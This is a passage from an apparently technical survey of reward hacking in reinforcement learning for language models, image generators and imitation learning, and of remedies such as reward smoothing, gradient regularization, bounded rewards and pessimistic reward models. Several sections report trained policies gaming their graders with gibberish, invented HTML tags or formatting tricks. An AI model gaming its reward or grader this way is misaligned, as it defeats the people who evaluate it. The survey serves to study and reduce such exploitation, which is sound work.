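However, it did not produce better policies. On 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3 Pro chose the policy trained with the coherent reward model 33.7 percent of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 34.3 percent of the time. The rest were ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. The method did achieve Nikulkov's aim of making training more efficient. PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final score during generation. A coherent reward model can also make this prediction, and using it in place of the value model cut peak memory by 27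 percent and the time per training step by 19 percent.

One variant also had 26 percent lower KL divergence at a similar validation score. This is not clear evidence of reduced exploitation, because the variant used a fixed replacement for the value model, and Nikulkov suspects that removing the noise of value-model updates lowered the divergence. The experiment shows that a reward model can be much smoother along each response and still produce a policy of the same quality, but it did not measure reward hacking directly.

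### How far to trust the judges

All of these win rates come from language models or other reward models judging the finished policies, not from human raters. Bukharin and colleagues provide evidence of how much such judges can miss. For each reward model they attacked, four people examined 50 of the adversary's response pairs without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models judged similar pairs. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the attack had worked, meaning that the higher-scoring response was actually worse.

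| Reward model under attack | Humans (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Llama 405B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Llama 405B identified less than a third as many of the successful attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model as the human raters did. Inconsistent verdicts may explain some of that gap, since a language model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped order. Even so, a judge that misses gibberish in the middle of an answer would also miss it in a trained policy's output.

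The same two language models judged the policies in the Adv-RM experiments. The gold model in the synthetic setup was the 70-billion-parameter reward model from the table's middle row, so it was also vulnerable to the exploits the adversary had found. The true benefit of Adv-RM is larger than measured if policies trained on ordinary reward models hacked in ways that fooled the judges, and smaller if hardening pushed policies toward exploits that only the judges missed.

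The uncertainty matters most for the smallest effects. A win rate of 52 to 54 percent, like the one in the reinforcement learning experiments by Tamber and colleagues, could come from a modest difference in style that Gemini 3 Flash happens to rate higher. It is harder to explain by style why a policy stays above its starting point for two or three times as long according to several judges.

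## What do image generation and imitation learning show?

Smoothness is harder to test on text than on images or robot movements, because one changed token can reverse the meaning of a response. An image is a list of pixel values, and a simulated robot's state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, so developers can use ordinary Euclidean distance and compute gradients directly. The true reward of an image also changes gradually at small scales, so a reward model can give two identical-looking pictures the same score without losing accuracy. Researchers in both fields have tested smoothness more directly than language model researchers have, and some found large effects.

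### How image generators exploit their rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro-1B, a small image generator, on several rewards. HPS predicts which images people prefer, Grounding DINO detects the requested objects, and ORM is a language model trained to judge whether an image fits its prompt. Training on each reward mainly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes built around the objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Training on any of the three rewards, or on HPS and Grounding DINO combined, also produced malformed content, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

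To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a defect. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 percent of the pairs, barely better than chance, and ImageReward, another model of human preference, did so in 68 percent. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. An extra arm lowers these rewards little or not at all, which means they are too flat, so smoothing them wouldn't help.

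Hong and colleagues propose a remedy that makes the reward more sensitive. They ask a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, using a prompt tuned on about 200 examples, and add to the reward the model's probability of answering "no". On the WISE benchmark, this raised the HPS-trained generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The untrained generator scored 0.36 for realism, so by this measure training on HPS alone had already made images more realistic, despite the defects.

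### Flattening the reward around an image

Many popular generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Some fine-tuning methods for them use more than the reward model's score. They calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, then pass that information back to the generator's weights θ. If x(θ) is the image and J is the matrix of derivatives of its pixels with respect to the weights, the update follows

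∇_θ r(x(θ)) = Jᵀ ∇_x r(x).

The generator therefore moves in whatever direction raises the reward fastest, even if that adds a pattern no person would notice or want. Attacks on image classifiers exploit gradients in the same way. Hong and colleagues cite earlier suspicions that this makes these methods easier to hack, although their own generator learned its exploits through ordinary reinforcement learning.

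Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, change the gradient without retraining the reward model. They replace the score of an image with the lowest score in a small neighborhood around it:

r̃(x) = min r(x + ε) over all changes ε shorter than ρ.

Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so the method takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest and uses the score there. To first order, that score is r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, so the generator is rewarded for a high score and penalized where the reward is steep.

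This operation removes narrow peaks but not long slopes. If a peak is much narrower than ρ, its neighborhood includes low-scoring images, so the minimum is low even at the peak. If the score rises steadily with color saturation, the minimum is slightly lower everywhere but rises just as fast. The flattened reward can even have the same Lipschitz constant as the original, so the method doesn't strictly limit slope.

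Kim and Sim also measure how sharp the reward is around the generator's images. Their sharpness score is the average of r(x) − r̃(x), which is at most L · ρ for a reward model with Lipschitz constant L. While fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS, they tracked this score alongside ratings from PickScore and ImageReward, two preference models that the generator was not trained on. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so images from sharper regions tended to get worse ratings.

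These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The measurements come from successive stages of training, so anything that rises steadily as a generator deteriorates would correlate similarly. Kim and Sim also report choosing the one-step measure because it correlated best with the other preference scores.

### Does flattening produce better images?

Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT) combines the flattened reward with a second change. Before generating an image, it shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, then computes the update using the shifted weights. This favors generators whose reward stays high when their weights change slightly. The second change addresses sensitivity to the policy's weights, not the smoothness of the reward model, so the two changes need separate tests.

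Kim and Sim ran those tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four fine-tuning methods, all trained on HPS. The table gives ImageReward scores. The generator scored −0.069 before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | Ordinary | Image flattening | Weight flattening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
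| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Flattening the reward around the image helped with every method, even without the change to the weights. This is the most direct evidence that removing sharp peaks from a fixed reward can improve a trained policy. The results were less consistent on PickScore, where either change alone slightly lowered the DRTune result, from 21.91 to 21.83.

The table's figure for DRTune with both changes is uncertain. The paper's text and its comparison of the separate parts both give 0.903, but its main results table gives 1.452. The main results table also lists 0.903 for ReFL instead of 0.932, so 1.452 is probably an error.

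AlignProp shows the clearest sign of hacking. Ordinary training raised HPS, the score used for training, from 23.57 to 24.93, while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With both kinds of flattening, HPS reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. In the other comparisons too, the training score rose at least slightly more with flattening than without it. A method that only stopped the generator from exploiting the reward would be expected to lower that score. Flattening apparently also made the reward easier to optimize, which may account for much of the gain.

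Kim and Sim repeated the experiment on larger generators. These are the results with DRTune:

| Generator | PickScore: untrained / ordinary / RSA-FT | ImageReward: untrained / ordinary / RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 22.56 / 22.78 / 22.94 | 0.921 / 1.095 / 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 22.40 / 22.33 / 22.41 | 1.123 / 1.162 / 1.212 |
| Flux.1-dev | 22.51 / 22.59 / 22.67 | 0.906 / 0.926 / 0.961 |

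The gains are consistent but small, and ordinary training had done little measurable harm for flattening to undo. Only Stable Diffusion 3 lost PickScore points during ordinary training, and RSA-FT brought its score back to roughly where it started. RSA-FT also didn't consistently keep generators closer to their starting point. With RSA-FT, drift from the untrained model, measured by FID (a standard distance between sets of images), fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

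The researchers set ρ, the size of the neighborhood, to 0.01. If that is a Euclidean distance over a whole 512 by 512 pixel image, as their formula implies, spreading it evenly changes each of the 786,432 pixel values by about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 percent of one brightness level. Either the reward model is extremely jagged at this scale, or something other than the removal of peaks explains part of the improvement. A larger neighborhood was worse. With image flattening alone on Stable Diffusion 3, ρ = 0.1 gave a PickScore of 22.25, below the 22.33 of ordinary training. The researchers compared values of ρ on the same test prompts they used for their results, which may have made the chosen setting look slightly better than it is.

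Nearly all the evidence for RSA-FT comes from other reward models. ImageReward failed to prefer the clean image in about a third of Hong's pairs, so a generator could raise its ImageReward score and still draw extra limbs. Kim and Sim also collected ratings from 17 people, but they say the group was too small for firm conclusions.

### Learning a reward from an expert

In adversarial imitation learning, the reward model changes along with the policy. The developer has recordings of an expert, such as a simulated robot that already walks well, but no reward function. A network called the discriminator learns to estimate the probability D that a state and action came from the expert. The policy's reward increases with D and is commonly −log(1 − D). Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator, so the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's latest behavior. The best-known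 version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

A discriminator trained on few recordings can memorize them. It then gives expert actions a high reward and everything else almost none, which leaves isolated peaks with no slope leading up to them. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that the discriminator in one widely used method was not smooth and that its predictions had high variance. A policy trained on such a reward can't find the high scores, which is the opposite of the problem a language model has when it overoptimizes.

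*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) tested whether a smoother reward solves this. The policies learned to control simulated robots from ten recordings of about 50 steps each. They also learned from stored experience ("off-policy" learning) to save time in the simulator. Another network, the critic, estimated the total future reward of each action, partly from its own earlier estimates.

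The researchers added the usual gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss, with a target slope of 1. Without it, the policies collected almost no reward in the actual task. Spectral normalization of the discriminator helped slightly, and combining it with noisy labels helped considerably more, but in both cases the policies fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to expert performance. A version that penalized only slopes above 1 worked about as well, so the slope needed only an upper limit.

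The limit could also be too tight. A target slope of 0 prevented learning unless the penalty had a very small weight.

The need for the penalty depended on the training method. In the original, on-policy form of GAIL, policies reached peak performance without the penalty, and did so sooner on two of the five tasks. The penalty helped on the other three, including Humanoid, the hardest. Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference between training methods to the critic, which can reproduce a sharp peak in the reward in its own estimates and then base further estimates on them.

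### Where the reward needs to be smooth

Blondé and colleagues also compared three places to apply the gradient penalty: along straight lines between the policy's actions and the expert's, in a wide region around the expert's actions, and in a wide region around the policy's own. All three helped, but the penalty along the lines generally gave the best and steadiest results. The researchers suggest that it creates a gradual rise in reward from the policy's current actions to the expert's. The lines also move with the policy, while the wide regions keep their size and increasingly cover actions that the policy will never try again.

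They then checked how well the slope limit held along the policy's path, using a score that equals 1 when the discriminator's slope is within the limit and approaches 0 as the slope grows. The score was close to 1 with the penalty along lines, between 0.1 and 0.7 with the other two penalties, and near 0 with no penalty. Settings with higher scores also produced better policies. This suggests that a discriminator doesn't become smooth without a penalty, but that a penalty can keep it smooth where the policy goes.

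A smooth discriminator doesn't guarantee a smooth reward, however. If D has a slope of at most 1, the reward −log(1 − D) has a slope of at most 1/(1 − D), which is about 1 when D is near zero and 2 when D is 0.5. For the alternative reward, log D, the maximum slope is 1/D, or 100 when D is 0.01. Early in training, D is close to zero for the policy's actions because the discriminator recognizes them easily, so log D can be very steep. Blondé and colleagues suggest this is one reason log D performed poorly in their tests.

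### From a smooth reward to a smooth value

Policies in these experiments follow the critic's estimate of total future reward, called the value, more than the reward at any single step. Blondé and colleagues therefore ask whether a smooth reward makes the value smooth. Assume that the simulation and the policy involve no randomness. Let δ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward, let γ be the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards, and let g be the most that one step can stretch the distance between two state-action pairs. A small change now can grow by a factor of g at every step, so the reward k steps later has a slope of at most δgᵏ. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

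slope of the value ≤ δ · (1 + γg + (γg)² + …) = δ / (1 − γg), if γg < 1.

The published theorem has a smaller bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C plays the role of g². Its proof wrongly assumes that the square of a sum never exceeds the sum of the squares. A robot that never moves is a counterexample. If its reward is δ times its position and γ is 0.99, its total future reward is 100δ times its position, so the value has a slope of 100δ. The published bound is only 7.1δ, while the corrected one is exactly 100δ.

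After the correction, a smooth reward still gives a smooth value if the simulation and the policy don't magnify small differences too much. If they do, the limit grows very quickly. With g = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, it reaches about 57,000δ after 100 steps, however smooth the reward is at each step.

Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, prove a related result that allows randomness, under a condition on how differences spread from one step to the next. They use it to make policies withstand noisy sensors. During training, they search for the small change to a state that most alters the discriminator's output, then penalize that alteration. The resulting policies performed significantly better than ordinary GAIL policies when observations were noisy at test time. Smoothness in the reward can therefore carry over to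 the policy's behavior. But the discriminator isn't used after training, so this result shows robustness to bad sensor readings, not resistance to reward hacking.

### Is the constraint really necessary?

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) posed the strongest challenge to Blondé's claim in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a much larger study. They trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. On four of the tasks Blondé had used, they got excellent results with no explicit regularization of the discriminator, meaning no added term or constraint to keep it from overfitting. The discriminator's learning rate partly explains this. Without a regularizer, the best rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and a discriminator that learns so slowly may have less chance to memorize the recordings.

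Regularization mattered more on harder tasks, such as Humanoid and the control of a five-fingered hand, and when the recordings came from people instead of trained agents. Spectral normalization performed best overall, though its results were weak in Blondé's experiments. Gradient penalties did slightly worse, matching dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that don't explicitly limit the slope.

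In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also encourage smoothness, only less directly. This is plausible but makes their claim harder to test, because almost any method that reduces overfitting also makes a network somewhat smoother. Orsini's results fit equally well with the view that overfitting is the problem and smoothness is one of several ways to reduce it. Blondé and colleagues limited their claim to their own computing setup, with one main configuration, and it holds within those limits.

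Later work has kept using the constraint. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) found that removing it led to severe overfitting, in which expert recordings received extremely high rewards and the policies became much worse. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), applying spectral normalization to the discriminator appeared to improve stability and performance, but applying it to the value network made no noticeable difference.

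*Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2025) builds the smoothness constraint into the definition of the reward. It trains a function h to be low on expert data and high on the policy's data, while limiting its slope (its Lipschitz constant) to at most 1. The largest possible gap between the two averages of h is then the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behavior and the expert's. Without the limit, multiplying h by 1,000 would multiply the gap by 1,000, so the gap would not measure how far apart the behaviors are. The reward is e^(−h). Because h is never negative, the reward stays between 0 and 1 and its slope is also at most 1. The method worked on Humanoid tasks, in some cases with as few as 20 recorded steps.

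### What carries over to language models

Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses only the reward model's score, so the policy can't follow the reward model's gradient in steep directions, which is the route RSA-FT tries to block. A language policy can find an exploit only by sampling it, so very narrow reward peaks are harder to find and removing them is less valuable.

The flattened reward is also difficult to define for discrete text. For images, one gradient step finds a nearby low score, but a 100-token response has about 10 million neighbors that differ by one token if the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. Even a perfect search would be harmful when correctness depends on a single digit. A correct solution ending in "42" has a wrong neighbor ending in "43", so taking the minimum over neighbors would reduce its reward to that of a wrong solution. Taking the minimum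 over paraphrases instead would avoid this, if they preserve the meaning.

An even more important difference is that the discriminator in imitation learning keeps training, while a language model's reward model usually stays fixed for the whole run. When an imitation policy finds a behavior that fools the discriminator, that behavior becomes a negative example in the next round of training. Smoothness therefore has to limit exploitation only until the discriminator learns to reject the behavior. If the reward model is fixed, the policy can keep exploiting any error that smoothing doesn't remove.

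Blondé and colleagues include one fixed reward in their comparison, and its failure looks much like reward hacking. Random expert distillation trains a reward network on the expert's recordings, then freezes it before policy training starts. The policies learned to stay upright until time ran out but did not improve further. Once they resembled the expert well enough, nearly all actions earned the same reward. The researchers did not add a gradient penalty to this method, but smoothing would hardly have helped, because the reward was already too flat to distinguish standing from walking well.

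The case for smoothing the critic's target is also weaker for language models. PPO's value model could spread a sharp reward in the same way, but GRPO has no value model.

Blondé's comparison of penalties suggests where developers of language models might apply a smoothness penalty. The penalty worked best when applied between the policy's current behavior and good examples, a region that shifted as the policy changed. A reward model trained once on old comparisons does not receive this penalty near the responses that the policy produces later. Applying it there would require updating the reward model while the policy trains.

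*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial imitation to language models by training a discriminator that rewards individual tokens in a model's reasoning. The paper warns that a discriminator updated only once per policy step is noisy and open to reward hacking. Its remedies are to train the discriminator more often, keep old examples in its training data and clip each token's reward to a fixed range, but none of these limits the slope of the reward.

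## How does smoothing the reward compare with other ways to limit exploitation?

Smoothing limits the slope of the reward. Developers can instead limit its range, lower it where the reward model has little evidence, or limit how much the policy changes. Gradient regularization, a newer method, steers training toward policies whose average score hardly changes when their weights change slightly.

These limits work against different exploits. The table shows the expected effect of each on three examples: a 3-point spike one token away from an ordinary response, padding that adds 0.005 points per token, and gibberish that scores 26 points higher than a good answer.

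| What the method limits | Spike | Padding | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the reward | Shrinks it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Range of the reward | Caps the gain | Slows it at high scores | Removes most of the lead |
| Confidence far from data | Helps if uncertainty is high there | Helps if uncertainty is high there | Probably lowers the score |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | Little effect | Partly limits it | Blocks it |
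| Sensitivity to the policy's weights | Steers away from it | Little effect | Helps only if the region is sharp |

### Steering the policy toward flat regions

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which had the earlier title *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains the policy to maximize

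J − γ · ‖∇J‖².

Here J is the policy's average score, ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, the researchers would penalize the reward model's error on the policy's current responses, but measuring that error takes new comparisons at every step. They argue that a small gradient can stand in for it:

1. Penalizing the gradient leads training to flat maxima, where a small change in the weights barely lowers the average score.
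2. Changing the weights slightly also changes the outputs slightly, so near a flat maximum, neighboring outputs get similar scores.
3. If the true reward is Lipschitz, neighboring outputs deserve similar scores, so a reward model that is much steeper than the true reward must be wrong.

Step 3 comes with a formula. Let M be the Lipschitz constant of the true reward, and consider pairs of responses at most δ apart, whose true rewards differ by at most Mδ. Let p be the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair and have scores more than K apart, where K is larger than Mδ. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

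2 · (σ(K) − σ(Mδ))² · p.

With K = 3 and Mδ = 0.5, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer one response more than 95 percent of the time, on pairs where they would prefer either response at most 62 percent of the time. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

The formula proves that a steep reward model is inaccurate, but the researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. They warn that gradient regularization could cause reward hacking there, though they did not observe this. The penalty disappears when every response to a prompt earns the same score, because the gradient is then zero. A policy that already answers every prompt with "Solution", and always gets full marks from a flawed judge, would therefore incur no penalty.

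Step 2 is the weakest step for language models. It assumes that outputs are continuous vectors, normally distributed around a mean, and that the slope of the reward changes gradually. Tokens are discrete, so the researchers suggest measuring distance in a model's hidden states instead. The proof has a gap even when outputs are continuous. It gives an upper limit on how far outputs can move before the score drops, based on the most that a change in weights can move them. A guarantee needs a lower limit, which depends on the direction in which outputs move least and could be much smaller.

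### The update and its cost

The exact gradient of ‖∇J‖² involves second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. The method approximates it with two ordinary gradients:

1. Calculate the gradient g of the training loss at the current weights.
2. Shift the weights by ε · g, which makes the loss slightly worse.
3. Calculate the gradient g′ at the shifted weights, using the same responses and rewards.
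4. Return to the original weights and update them with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε.

On a flat surface, g′ equals g, so the extra term disappears. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the update was g′, apart from limits on gradient size. Kim and Sim's weight flattening for image generators works almost the same way, since it also computes the update at weights shifted toward a lower reward.

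The method adds little time because generating responses takes up most of each step. In one setup, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with the method and 0.06 without it. Sampling new responses at the shifted weights would follow the theory more closely, but in a test with one run per setting, it lowered the best win rate from 58.4 to 53.0 percent.

### Resetting the reference policy

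The researchers first tested the link between flatness and accuracy with reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but make the current policy the new reference policy every 200 steps. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold model. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and then shrank once the score leveled off. The policy's sharpness and the reward model's loss on the policy's responses shrank too.

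Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for Pythia 1B, from 68.5 to 76.4 percent for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for Qwen2.5 0.5B. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the win rate fell slightly from 82.5 to 82.0 percent.

Resets also loosen the KL penalty. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so the optimal policy after k rounds is the same as after one round at strength β/k. The looser penalty doesn't fully explain the benefit of resets, because with Pythia 1B they gave higher gold scores than any fixed β the researchers tried, at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Lowering β in stages helped, but less than resets did.

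That result rules out a weaker penalty as the full explanation, but it doesn't prove that flatness is the cause, because gradients often shrink as training converges. The researchers also suggest that each new reference policy keeps the next round near the good region found in the previous round.

### Results against a KL penalty

The explicit gradient penalty needs no reference policy. The researchers compared it with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models, using three kinds of grader. The AlpacaFarm rows show the percentage of wins against reference responses, and the other rows show percentage accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems.

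| Task and grader | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, program | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, program | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
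| GSM8K, language model judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every comparison, including all three runs of the full AlpacaFarm pipeline with the 1.5B model, where it led by 1.6 to 3.2 points. It also reached its best result sooner in those runs, in 8.5 to 22.1 minutes compared with 19.8 to 41.1 for the KL penalty. However, reference resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model, scoring 42.4 percent compared with 40.2 for gradient regularization.

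The largest gains came with the language model judge, which was given the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the 0.5B policy learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5B policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent.

The KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage in some of these comparisons, because the researchers tried only two strengths of it for the 3B model and did not tune it for mathematics. GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the AlpacaFarm preferences and judged the results.

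Gradient regularization produced gains even when a program graded the answers and there was no learned reward model whose errors it could have avoided. The program checked answers exactly but also gave points for formatting, which the unregularized policy pursued at the expense of accuracy. On the harder MATH dataset, also graded by a program, regularization raised accuracy from 54.8 to 57.6 percent. The method may therefore improve learning in general, and some of its gains on other tasks may have little to do with reward hacking.

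Gradient regularization is easier to apply than smoothing because it requires no measure of distance between texts and no retraining of the reward model, and it works with any grader. But it provides no guarantees about the finished policy.

### Limiting the range of the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward, replaces the score with

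σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is the reference policy's response to the same prompt. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that raters would prefer the new response. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

Limiting the range helps against the gibberish that a slope limit can't exclude. If the reference response scores 10, the gibberish (43.8) and GPT-5's answers (17.5) both score very close to 1 after the transformation, and the gibberish's 26-point lead shrinks to less than 0.001. The transformation also almost erases the difference between a good answer and an excellent one.

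Applying a logistic function to the difference between a response's reward and a reference reward also lowers the slope, though less reliably. The logistic function has a maximum slope of 1/4, so a reward with Lipschitz constant L has a constant of at most L/4 after the transformation. Where a response scores 3 points above the reference, the slope is at most 0.045 · L. But if one edit can raise a score from far below the reference to far above it, the transformed reward still jumps from almost 0 to almost 1.

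Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge its responses against those the model gave before reinforcement learning. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its average | 0.0 |
| Several reward models with averaged weights | 60.7 |
| Score rescaled between its minimum and maximum so far | 67.0 |
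| Preference As Reward | 70.8 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits depended on a running average and rose with the policy's scores. Preference As Reward instead compares each response with responses from a fixed reference policy. When Fu and colleagues doubled the training length, the win rate stayed high with Preference As Reward but fell with the rescaled scores and the averaged reward models.

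These runs used a weak KL penalty of 0.005, which helps explain why training on the raw score collapsed. In a separate test, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so the table does not show that limiting the range beats a well-tuned KL penalty. Limiting the range had little effect on a run's best checkpoint, and its main benefit was to keep the policy good for longer, so it mattered less when training stopped.

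The reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. A policy can still gain another 0.2 by raising the predicted preference from 0.8 to 1, so the incentive to exploit the reward model weakens but doesn't disappear.

The training algorithm also matters. With GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B still overoptimized, though its win rate ended near 62 percent instead of 52. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score did slightly better, at 84 percent compared with 81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO having no value model to destabilize. Another likely reason is that GRPO's normalization enlarges the small differences that the logistic function leaves at high scores.

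### Lowering scores where the reward model is uncertain

Pessimistic methods estimate how unsure the reward model is about a response and reduce the reward accordingly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for the size of the reduction. They treat the score as a random quantity and let an adversary shift its distribution toward lower values, at a cost of β per nat. The worst case is

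−β · log E[exp(−r/β)].

If the uncertainty is normal with mean μ and variance v, this equals μ − v/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1, for an average of 1.4. The formula gives 1.32 when β is 10, 0.43 when β is 1, and −0.84 when β is 0.1, which is close to the lowest score. The normal approximation fails at β = 0.1, where it gives −5.8, far below any of the ten scores.

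Hahami and colleagues use the same β in the uncertainty penalty and the KL penalty, though they note that the two values could differ. With a shared β, a strong KL penalty makes the uncertainty penalty almost disappear, so training with both barely differs from training with KL alone. The formula also depends entirely on the uncertainty estimate. If all ten reward models make the same error, their scores don't differ and the reward stays too high.

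*From Curiosity to Caution* estimates uncertainty with a single reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and its prediction error is the penalty. With the best of 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K was 71.5 percent using the reward model alone and 81.1 percent with the penalty added. Choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3 percent, so most of the benefit came from avoiding unusual answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model gave 22.1 percent, while combining it with the penalty gave only 11.0 percent.

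Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Their method, PET, minimizes

(average score of best-of-n responses) − (average score of reference responses) + c · (Bradley-Terry loss).

PET uses the current reward model to select the best-of-n responses, and each update lowers their scores relative to the reference responses. The last term, with weight c, keeps the model consistent with the raters' choices. Adversarial training of reward models also uses high-scoring responses, but only those that a second reward model rates badly, whereas PET lowers the scores of its top choices whether or not they are bad.

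Xu and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows win rates against human summaries, judged by Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

PET prevented the collapse that occurred without a KL penalty. A policy can evidently move far from its reference without becoming worse, which supports the view that KL divergence is a crude measure of danger. But PET performed hardly better than ordinary training with a KL penalty. Its lead was clearer at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was known and PET scored 98.3 percent compared with 91.8 percent.

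The accompanying theorem compares PET with any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover well. It assumes that some model of the chosen type matches the true reward exactly, and it doesn't cover the PPO policies in the table. Its bound is also too loose to be useful. With 100,000 comparisons and rewards between −5 and 5, it allows PET to fall short of the other policy by more than 17 points, when the largest possible gap is 10.

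Pessimism can make up for a weakness of a slope limit, which allows scores to rise with distance from the data as easily as to fall. Suppose that the true reward is M-Lipschitz and that its values are known for some labeled responses yᵢ. The true reward of any other response y is then at least the largest of the values

r*(yᵢ) − M · distance(y, yᵢ).

A reward function that uses this minimum is also M-Lipschitz and never overestimates the true reward. With M = 0.1 per token edit, gibberish 2,048 edits from every labeled response would score about 205 points below the best of them. But a labeled response always gets the highest score, so the safest policy for those prompts is to copy the best labeled response. Raters' comparisons are also noisy and show only differences between rewards.

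### Limiting movement by meaning

A KL penalty doesn't depend on what words mean. If the reference policy would write "cat", and "kitten" and "table" are equally unlikely, KL penalizes a switch to either one equally. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a Wasserstein distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities. The penalty for moving probability from one token to another grows with the distance between their embeddings, so a switch to "kitten" is penalized less than a switch to "table". A fast approximation, the Sinkhorn distance, makes this practical and adds 2.5 percent to training time.

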